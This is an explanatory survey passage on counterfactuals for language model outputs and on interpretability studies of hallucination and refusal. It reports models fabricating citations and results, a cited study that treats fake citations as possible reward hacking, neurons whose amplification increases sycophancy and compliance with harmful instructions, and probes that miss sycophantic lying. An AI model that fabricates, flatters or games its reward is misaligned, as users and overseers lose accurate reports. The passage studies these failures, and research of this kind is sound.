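A common way to sample a word is to lay the possible words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. Suppose the model wrote "unchanged". If the words are in the order rises, falls, unchanged, the point was above 0.9, and it also gives "unchanged" for the changed prompt. If the order is rises, unchanged, falls, the point was between 0.6 and 0.7, which gives "falls" for the changed prompt. The counterfactual therefore depends on the order of the words, which is an arbitrary detail of the software. The order can't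 be inferred from any amount of output, because each word has the same probability under either order, whatever the prompt. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four categories.

Asking a model what it would have written does not produce a valid counterfactual either. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024) point out that current models keep no record of the sampler's state, and argue that this design prevents them from reasoning about alternatives to their own outputs. The model's answer is new text generated from a new prompt. It may be a good guess about the model's habits, which experimenters can test, but it did not come from the three steps.

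### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Chatzi's and Ravfogel's groups independently proposed the same remedy, which is to specify the sampler. Their choice, the Gumbel-max method, draws a separate noise value for every token. It takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

This selects each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. All the randomness is now in the $g_i$, so once they are known, the text is determined. A counterfactual keeps the same $g_i$ and replaces $p_i$ with the probabilities $p_i^*$ for the changed prompt.

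Suppose the model wrote "falls" for the original prompt, and the noise values were 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4:

| Word | Noise | Score, original prompt | Score, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| falls | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| unchanged | 0.4 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

"Falls" has the highest score both times, as it would with any noise that gave it the highest score the first time. Changing the prompt adds $\log(p_i^*/p_i)$ to each word's score, and the ratio $p_i^*/p_i$ is 4/3 for "falls", 1 for "unchanged" and 5/6 for "rises". "Falls" already had the highest score and gains the most, so it stays highest. With the noise held fixed, the model is certain to write "falls", while a fresh sample from the changed prompt would give "falls" only 40% of the time, and "rises" would still be the most probable word.

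The other two starting points leave some uncertainty:

| The model had written | Then "rises" | Then "falls" | Then "unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 83.3% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| falls | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| unchanged | 0 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Fresh sample, whatever it had written | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The first three rows average to the last row when weighted by how often the model writes each word for the original prompt (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). Holding the noise fixed therefore affects only which original answer is paired with which new one, not how the model behaves overall. The zeros follow from a rule that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to switch to another word only if that word's probability grew by a larger factor than the probability of the word actually written.

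Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator at every token so they could recreate the noise exactly. In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds the Golden Isle, reaches for its gold and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The second story began word for word like the first, but this captain wished for her lost love and got him back. With new noise, the story changed after a few words. Across 2,000 user questions, with one word changed at a time, reusing the noise also kept the new text closer to the original than new noise did. This held with top-p sampling, although stability is no longer guaranteed.

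Pairing outputs in this way can reveal patterns that averages hide. Llama 3 generated 114 fictional census records in which men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues switched each person's sex and kept the sampling noise the same, most incomes stayed the same, fell if the person had been a man, or rose if the person had been a woman, which is evidence of a bias in the model.

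When the random noise used to generate a text wasn't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues recover noise that could have produced it. At each position, they draw a plausible value for the winning token's score, draw the other tokens' scores from below it, and subtract the log-probabilities. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of counterfactuals. They also change the model instead of the prompt. In GPT2-XL, an older model, they edited the stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome and regenerated 75 sentences about the museum. Only 54.6% of the new sentences placed it in Rome. Some of those also changed the museum's history. One credited its founding to a Pope Hadrian in 1108, where the original had credited a Bernard le Gendre in 1308.

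In another of their pairs, Llama 3 described Richard Joseph Grosh as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With the same noise, the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions described him as a politician. He was an academic, so both descriptions are false. The second text is still a valid counterfactual of the first, because validity doesn't depend on truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which adds independent noise from one distribution to each option's score and picks the highest. They argue that under this model, with more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. But they defend Thurstone's model mainly by precedent, and they acknowledge that other stable samplers exist and can give different counterfactuals.

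### The case for simply running the model again

Beckers thinks that most of this machinery is unnecessary. On the simple semantics, as Beckers calls it, the way to find out what the model might have written for $x^*$ is to run it on $x^*$:

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The original answer $y$ drops out entirely. In the example, "falls" gets 40% whatever the model wrote before.

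The argument depends on how one interprets a language model's sampler. Taken literally, the sampler is a deterministic program that imitates chance, perhaps seeded by the time of day. The answer to "What would it have written for $x^*$?" would then change if the model ran on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, though nobody who asks that question cares about the day. Beckers prefers to treat the sampler as real chance. Seeing the model write "falls" then tells us how chance turned out after one text, but not how it would have turned out after another. Because every token depends on the whole prompt, no observed outcome carries over when the prompt changes. The Gumbel method fits neither reading, because it replaces the sampler with one chosen for its convenient properties and treats the result as the same model.

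On this view, the Gumbel choice adds a bias towards similarity. Suppose a thousand answers are equally likely under both prompts and the model gave the first. Stability requires the model to give the first answer again with certainty, whereas a rerun would do so once in a thousand times. Gumbel noise goes further than stability requires. In another of Beckers's examples, the original answer becomes impossible under the new prompt, and the two others, previously equally likely, now have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel method changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing in the original answer favoured either one.

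The example of the thousand answers also supports an objection to Beckers. If a change to the prompt alters no probabilities, such as a stray space that the network ignores, many people would say that the model would still have written the same thing. Under the simple semantics, the same answer would be very unlikely. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same outputs for every prompt.

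Beckers accepts that similarity is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. But it is a hindrance when the aim is to explain an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer. Beckers therefore proposes directly imposing whatever restriction a task needs, by discarding the excluded outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This can enforce stability without Gumbel noise, but it changes the distribution of answers. In the batch-size example, the restricted answers average to 30% "rises", 62% "falls" and 8% "unchanged", whereas the model actually produces 50%, 40% and 10% for the changed prompt. Because the restriction deliberately skews the answers, they can't also be used to describe the model's behaviour.

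### Comparing meanings instead of words

Keeping "falls" causes a more practical problem. A fall in accuracy means that doubling the batch size made the results worse, but a fall in the error rate means it made them better, so the method reversed the finding by keeping the word.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a text adventure to argue against token-level counterfactuals. A model meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual asked for is what the model would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Holding the sampling noise fixed for each token makes "2" more likely in the jungle too, so the model's cautious choice is treated as evidence that it would have made a reckless one.

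Their method adds a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is brave or cautious, and applies Pearl's steps to that. It infers the noise behind "cautious", works out how likely caution is in the new situation, and only then returns to the available options. If the result is caution, each option $a$ in the new situation $s'$ gets the probability

$$P(a \mid \text{cautious}, s') = \frac{P(\text{cautious} \mid a, s')\,P(a \mid s')}{P(\text{cautious} \mid s')}$$

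If the model would pick the jungle's three options with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the second is brave, the two cautious options get 0.6 and 0.4. This requires only sampling from the model, not access to its internals. Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals average back to the model's ordinary behaviour, a property they think any sound method should have.

The Gumbel rule can also be applied to the verdicts "better", "worse" and "same". The model's original verdict was "worse", and its probability goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the largest relative increase of the three. The verdict therefore remains "worse" with certainty, which for an error rate means "rises". Depending on the choice, the same model and the same two prompts have now yielded "falls" for certain, "rises" for certain, and a 40% chance of "falls".

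Pona and colleagues report that, in tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, their counterfactuals kept the original meaning more consistently than token-level ones. They built the method to do this, so the tests show that it works as designed, but not that meaning is the right thing to hold fixed. The results also depend on how meaning is divided into categories, which an expert can define or another language model can propose. A researcher who sorted the adventurer's options by noise instead of courage would get different counterfactuals. Too few categories lose relevant differences, and too many make the result hard to interpret.

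### What a researcher could report

Running the model again supports a sentence like "for the changed prompt, the model wrote 'falls' in 40% of samples", with the settings and the number of samples, and it also supports "it might have written 'rises'". One run of each prompt does not support "it would have written 'rises'" or the claim that the new wording caused a changed answer, since even the original prompt would produce "falls" again only 30% of the time.

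A researcher who holds the Gumbel noise fixed can write "with this sampler and the same noise, the model would have written 'falls'". The claim needs that qualification because another sampler with identical probabilities could produce a different word. The method also requires the model's probabilities and either control of its sampler or a reconstruction of the noise, so it can't be applied to an answer copied from a commercial chatbot that reveals neither its probabilities nor its sampler. If the report defines the category and explains how the noise was modelled, an abstract counterfactual supports a claim about that category, such as "the verdict on the larger batch size would still have been unfavourable", but not about the exact wording.

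To find out whether a classifier's accuracy falls when the batch size changes, somebody has to train it with both batch sizes. A patient who took a drug and survived cannot go back and skip it, but a researcher can report the chance that the patient would have survived without it, along with the causal model behind that figure, for example "57%, if the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it". Without that assumption, the trial supports only "between 14% and 57%".

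## What interpretability experiments find inside the model

When a language model writes an invented accuracy figure instead of "was not run", its network has usually given the figure a higher score. Interpretability researchers study how the network calculates these scores. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record and change.

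One way to read activations is to train a probe, which is a simple classifier. Researchers collect the activations $h$ from answers they have already marked right or wrong, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

agrees with the marks as closely as possible. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe has the order backwards.

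A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature after the kind of text that activates it.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If a model makes more mistakes about obscure people, a probe that only detects rare names will predict mistakes quite well. Changing the activations is a stronger test. Researchers can add a multiple of a feature's direction $d$, so that $h$ becomes $h+\alpha d$, or multiply a neuron's activation by some factor, where zero switches it off. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because everything else about the prompt and the network stays the same. But a large enough change can spoil any output, so careful researchers also try random changes of the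 same size.

### A default to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million features, traced which features affected which others, and checked the results by changing activations in the original model.

Researchers tested a language model on which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model completed a bare sentence about him with "Pickleball", but declined to answer when a user asked in a chat. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin's, strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened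 the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

The researchers then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing these features substantially in the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model declined. Activating them in the Batson question made the model invent an answer. The model's familiarity with Karpathy's name was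 apparently enough to stop it from declining, although it could not correctly name one of his papers.

Some of the results did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from the prompts that gave them satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. The Karpathy experiment therefore shows how one false citation can arise, but not how often false citations arise that way.

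### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three smaller models whose internals are public: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features active on nearly all names in one group and nearly none in the other. The best features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity. For example, the feature for unknown entities responded to "20 Angry Men" and the one for known entities to "12 Angry Men".

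Researchers tested whether the known-entity and unknown-entity features affect what the model writes by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. As in the Anthropic study, the changes were large, around twice the normal size of the whole activation vector, but the researchers also tried ten random features at the same strength for comparison.

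Researchers have partly explained how the unknown-entity feature works. Certain components later in the network copy facts about an entity from its name to the position where the answer will appear. Strengthening the feature makes these components attend less to the name, so they retrieve less information about the entity.

Another feature, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, may be more relevant to missing results. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.732). In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A result nobody measured is more like these cases than like an unfamiliar name, but the researchers tested the feature only on the same sort of questions about entities.

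### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons instead, in six models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For each neuron $j$ they measured

$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

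while the model wrote the words of the answer itself, where $h$ is the output of the neuron's layer and $h^{(j)}$ is the part of it that comes from that neuron. They then fitted a probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand survived, and the researchers called those that pointed towards false answers H-neurons.

On new trivia questions, the probe classified 70% to 84% of answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, its accuracy was 66% to 76%. Another test used questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The probe's accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five models, but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than random neurons. Random neurons reached 81% in one of the five, so some of these made-up questions must have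 been easy to spot.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, though not at every step. The models more often accepted false premises (such as by explaining the colour of cats' feathers), gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. This suggests that the neurons make models more likely to give users what the prompt asks for. A request to report how much accuracy fell in an ablation nobody ran also has a false premise, so this finding may apply to invented results better than the work on names does.

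Suppressing the neurons could also do harm. One of the compliance tests measured how often a model followed information in its prompt that contradicted what it had learned in training. A research agent should follow such information when its log contains a surprising result. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucination well enough, because a model also has to remain useful.

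Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. Their probes again predicted errors, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97, but the choice of neurons was largely arbitrary because the probes selected a few representatives of a pattern spread over many neurons. In the general-purpose model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

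Switching off the selected neurons lowered one model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the other's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because both drops are statistically significant. But they tested significance against the unchanged model, not against a model with random neurons switched off, and switching off random neurons also lowered the trivia score, to 48.2%. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the models refusing more often.

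### Wrong answers from a model that has the right one

The Karpathy example involves a model that lacks the fact. In other cases, a model answers a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under a slightly different one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) measured how certain models are when they make this second kind of error. Both used several measures of certainty, including how much the meaning of the answer varies between samples, and set a threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the threshold in 10% to 40% of the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and 9% to 43% in *HACK*, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

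The model was still more certain on average when it was right, so its certainty is informative. But a researcher who trusts every confident answer will accept a sizeable share of these errors, and teaching the model more facts would not prevent them. In a research paper, the closest equivalent is a wrong accuracy figure from a model that has the correct log in its prompt, rather than an invented result for an ablation that was never run.

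### Probes on unfamiliar material

Probes tend to do well in their developers' own tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, reports accuracies of at least 80% on every natural-language test set, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Anyone who wants to use a probe on research papers also needs to know how it performs on material unlike its training data.

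In one study, a probe that could separate true statements from false ones failed to detect fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained the probe on Tülu-3-8B's activations for 4,026 true and false statements, many of them about science. It separated new true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947. On 4,587 citations that the same model had written, about half of them fabricated, it scored 0.434, which was no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A new probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions, so the activations did contain a signal that the first probe had not learned. Question difficulty did not explain this signal, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522. Naboulsi warns that these results do not show that the model "knows" a citation is fake. The labels are also imperfect, because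 they came from an LLM judge that caught 78% of the fabricated citations in a sample checked by hand.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that probes can fail to transfer even between parts of a single reference. In Qwen2.5-32B, a probe for false titles was nearly useless for detecting false authors, and the same was true of every other pairing of title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a paper's identifier). A high score for the title therefore doesn't indicate whether the listed authors wrote the paper.

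| Work | Model | AUROC on the same kind of material | AUROC on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Tülu-3-8B | 0.947 | 0.434 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81–0.92 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 0.70–0.97 | 0.63–0.87 |

Results on ordinary questions are mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested probes of the H-neuron type in five models and six subject areas, and their average score fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 across subjects. *TriLens* (2026), which measures uncertainty at every layer, was trained on one of four question sets and averaged 0.907 on that set and 0.848 when tested on another. Two older probes averaged 0.738 and 0.678 in the same transfer test. Probes therefore often fail to transfer, but this depends on the method and on how different the new material is.

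Truth probes can fail to generalize even in large models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 within each kind of true or false statement but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Generalization can also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. In early layers the AUROC was about 0, meaning that the probes classified true sentences as false and false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers transferred well.

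A probe that predicts errors may also not help correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that researchers usually report detection and correction separately, often for different models. Chen and colleagues tried both in one model. They selected neurons for each part of a reference and regenerated about 100 references with those neurons switched off. Correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8% and correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. The comparison with random neurons gave a p-value of 0.062.

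The stronger result came from raising the title neurons to four times their normal activation, which reduced correct titles to 4.7%. But correct author lists also fell to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a mechanism for inventing titles.

### Familiar terms and missing results

A user might ask a model, "How much accuracy did ResNet-50 lose on ImageNet without data augmentation?" ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier and ImageNet a standard collection of pictures, and both appear in thousands of papers. If these terms activate the known-answer features as Karpathy's name did, they could suppress the model's tendency to decline even when nobody has run the experiment. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on recognition used people, films, songs and cities. Their questions about nonexistent things also contained a strange name that could signal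 that the thing didn't exist, a clue that is absent from a question about an ablation nobody ran.

Ferrando and colleagues traced how a model retrieves facts it learned in training. A research agent's results, if it has them at all, are in its prompt, so finding that a log has no entry for an ablation may involve other parts of the network.

Researchers could test this with two logs that differ only in whether they include the ablation. They would give the model each log and ask for the ablation's result, look for features that respond to the missing entry, and then change those features to see whether the model starts or stops inventing a number. None of the intervention experiments described here ran this test.

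## Experiments that ask models what would have happened

Researchers can also test a model's counterfactuals without looking inside the network. They ask the model which input would have changed its answer, then give it that input and see whether the answer changes. With greedy decoding, a single run shows whether the counterfactual was correct.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to give counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. In their opening example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model answers that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The clinician might give the patient that number as a target, so it matters whether the answer is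 true and whether 125 would have been enough.

### Mapping where a model's answer changes

The researchers built three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for a few features. The first describes 1,920 people by age and education, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The second describes 1,600 houses by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million. The third describes 1,936 patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts whether each has heart disease.

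Seven models classified every case, which gave the researchers each model's complete decision boundary, the line between the cases that get one answer and the cases that get the other. The models' accuracy about people's incomes did not matter, because the researchers only needed to know what each model would answer. For each case, the model then had to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite, and the researchers looked up the answer it had already given for the revised case.

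A revision is valid if the model does give the opposite answer to the revised case. It is minimal if no smaller revision would have changed the answer. To compare sizes, the researchers used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over all $p$ features:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

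If $z^*$ is the nearest case with the opposite answer, the excess distance of a revision $z'$ is

$$d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$$

This is zero for a minimal revision, and at most 1.

In the experiment, blood pressure runs from 110 to 180 in steps of 10, so let the man's be 140 instead of 135. Suppose that the model's answer changes at 120, and that no smaller change to his other features would change it. (The boundary is invented for illustration.) Blood pressure has a range of 70 and is one of four features, which gives these distances:

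| Revised blood pressure | Distance | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.036 | Heart disease | Invalid |
| 120 | 0.071 | No heart disease | Valid and minimal |
| 110 | 0.107 | No heart disease | Valid, excess distance 0.036 |

The assumption about the other features matters because making the man five years younger is a change of only 0.025. If that were enough to change the answer, it would be the minimal revision instead of 120.

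### Extreme revisions and failed ones

The models got one of two prompts. The open prompt asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to calculate the distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Dataset | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance of valid revisions | Exactly minimal |
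|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Open | 97.1% | 0.127 | 8.5% |
| Income | Minimal | 36.3% | 0.019 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Open | 95.6% | 0.363 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Minimal | 19.6% | 0.026 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Open | 97.9% | 0.357 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27.1% | 0.021 | 14.4% |

Across all three datasets, the models found an exactly minimal revision 2.9% of the time with the open prompt and 14.9% with the minimal prompt. The best single result was 31.5%, by Gemma 2 27B on the income dataset. More capable models had no clear advantage.

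The low excess distances under the minimal prompt make the models look better than they were, because the average excludes failed revisions. The models mostly made very small changes, which work only when a case is already close to the boundary. A successful change in such a case is likely to be close to minimal. Between half and two thirds of the successful revisions were exactly minimal.

With the open prompt, the models often chose values at the end of the scale. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house so that its price would exceed $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The model would have priced that house above $1.5 million whichever cheaper house it started from, so the explanation doesn't show whether one more bathroom would have been enough for the original house. *Beyond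 Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical uses, makes a similar point about diagnoses that change only after an implausible or excessive modification.

A failed minimal revision is a worse kind of error. "At 130, I would have answered that he has no heart disease" is a false counterfactual about the model, stated as a finding. It is hallucinated, because no run supports it. A clinician who believed it would overestimate how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in blood pressure. The extreme revisions were not based on runs either, but it is fairly safe to infer that a model will price a huge house above a small one.

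### Checking for simpler causes

Mayne and colleagues ran most models at temperature 0, so they repeated the experiment at 1.0. On the income data, average validity under the minimal prompt fell from 36.3% to 34.3%. They also had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house price data. None produced revisions that were both valid and minimal. Three other measures of distance showed the same trade-off between validity and minimality.

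Another possibility is that a model has no stable boundary to find. To test this, the researchers asked Llama the income question in 50 different wordings at temperature 1.0. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed revisions failed under all 50 wordings.

The arithmetic was not always the problem, either. When the models had to pick the closest of four houses by Gower's distance, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were right at least 98% of the time. The other four were right 58% to 72% of the time, so arithmetic may have held them back.

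The most informative check was to read the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 70B. In 30 traces chosen at random, the model did not try to predict its own answer to a revised house, although the prompt asked it to. It relied on general observations, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. These traces may not reflect everything the network computes.

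The researchers then gave the model a six-step procedure in which it had to propose a revision, predict its own answer, adjust the revision accordingly, and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose too. In one trace, the model started with a house of 10,000 square feet and calculated that 9,500 would be the smallest change. It then guessed, "based on my internal model", that the smaller house would probably cost less than $1.5 million, without working through any other candidate.

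Mayne and colleagues suggest that training does not encourage models to learn this skill. Pretraining rewards models for predicting text about the world, and the usual post-training never rewards them for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation.

### Other tasks and newer models

The closest thing to a replication, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), had much better results. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. The models had to make minimal edits that would change their own verdicts. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 82% of the reviews and 87% of the sentence pairs, and Qwen 2.5 72B succeeded on 94% of both. In the earlier study, Llama 3.3, which is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, succeeded only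 10% to 25% of the time on the three tables.

The tasks probably explain much of this gap. A model can make a review positive by replacing the words that carry the sentiment, but a blood pressure of 130 doesn't by itself show which side of the decision boundary it is on. The text edits may also go well past the boundary. In the study's sample prompt, a dull and predictable film becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", although a milder edit might have been enough. Nobody can list every possible review to find the nearest one with the opposite verdict, so the researchers measured how much of the text stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 72B's edits to reviews kept 78% of the text.

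The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, changed its verdict on only 3% of the reviews. The tabular experiment showed no such trend, possibly because all its models had at least 27 billion parameters.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the words responsible for a verdict before editing them. This usually made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate on reviews fell from 94% to 83%, so an explanation can look more sensible to a person while describing the model less accurately.

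These models date from 2024, and the study leaves open whether newer ones can find a minimal revision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, an easier test. Each model answered a question about, say, a patient and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

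$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

An improvement from 80% to 86%, for example, closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The 18 models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap.

Most of that gain did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the borrowed ones. The models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families.

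For the more capable models, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The two results can both be true. An explanation that mentions a patient's age and blood pressure helps an observer predict the model's answer for a similar patient, even if the model can't correctly state the blood pressure at which its answer changes. A user could then give some weight to a model's account of which features matter, but should rerun the model before believing a threshold, which takes one prompt.

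### Inferring the outcome

Rerunning the model does not help with a question about the world. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for where models go wrong on such questions. In their example, a student from a low-income family had no tutor, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam, and the question is what she would have scored with a tutor.

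The experiment divides the task into four stages. The model first identifies the variables, which in the tutoring example are tutoring, family income, hours of study and the score. It then draws a graph of which variable affects which. Next it identifies the change, here from no tutor to a tutor. Finally, it works out the consequences. In this case, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. Hours of study are a mediator, because part of the tutor's effect on the score passes through them.

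The researchers adapted 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code, and tested seven models. At each stage they gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages, so a mistake in the graph could not affect later results. They scored most stages by F1, which combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

The models drew the graph easily, mostly scoring above 90 out of 100, and were generally good at identifying the change. They had more trouble finding the mediator, which the text often leaves unstated. The last stage was hard even when the prompt included the correct graph and change. GPT-5 scored 88 for the outcome on everyday "what if" questions but 69 on one of the code datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75 and 47 on the same two. On all 11 datasets, every model did worse on the final outcome than on the mediator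 before it, as one would expect if errors build up along the chain.

Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning generally helped models identify the unstated variables. Combining these prompts with software that picks out the stated variables raised the outcome scores by 5 to 14 points in the four models and four datasets tested. The most elaborate prompts sometimes did worse than simple ones. In an example about a runner who collapses during a marathon, the expected mediator was dehydration, but one method led models to answer "overexertion" or "lack of training".

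Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but the sentence about the runner doesn't establish dehydration either, and overexertion is at least as plausible. In some of the measured errors, the model may therefore have filled a gap differently from the annotator. Scoring only one answer as correct here rewards a confident guess about something the text does not determine.

The tutoring example also omits the first of Pearl's three steps. Its equations have no noise terms, so the student's actual score of 78 isn't used to calculate the 85. Any other low-income student with a tutor would get the same prediction. The 85 is therefore a forecast, and a model could score well on such questions without being able to use what happened to this student.

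### A setting where networks learn the whole procedure

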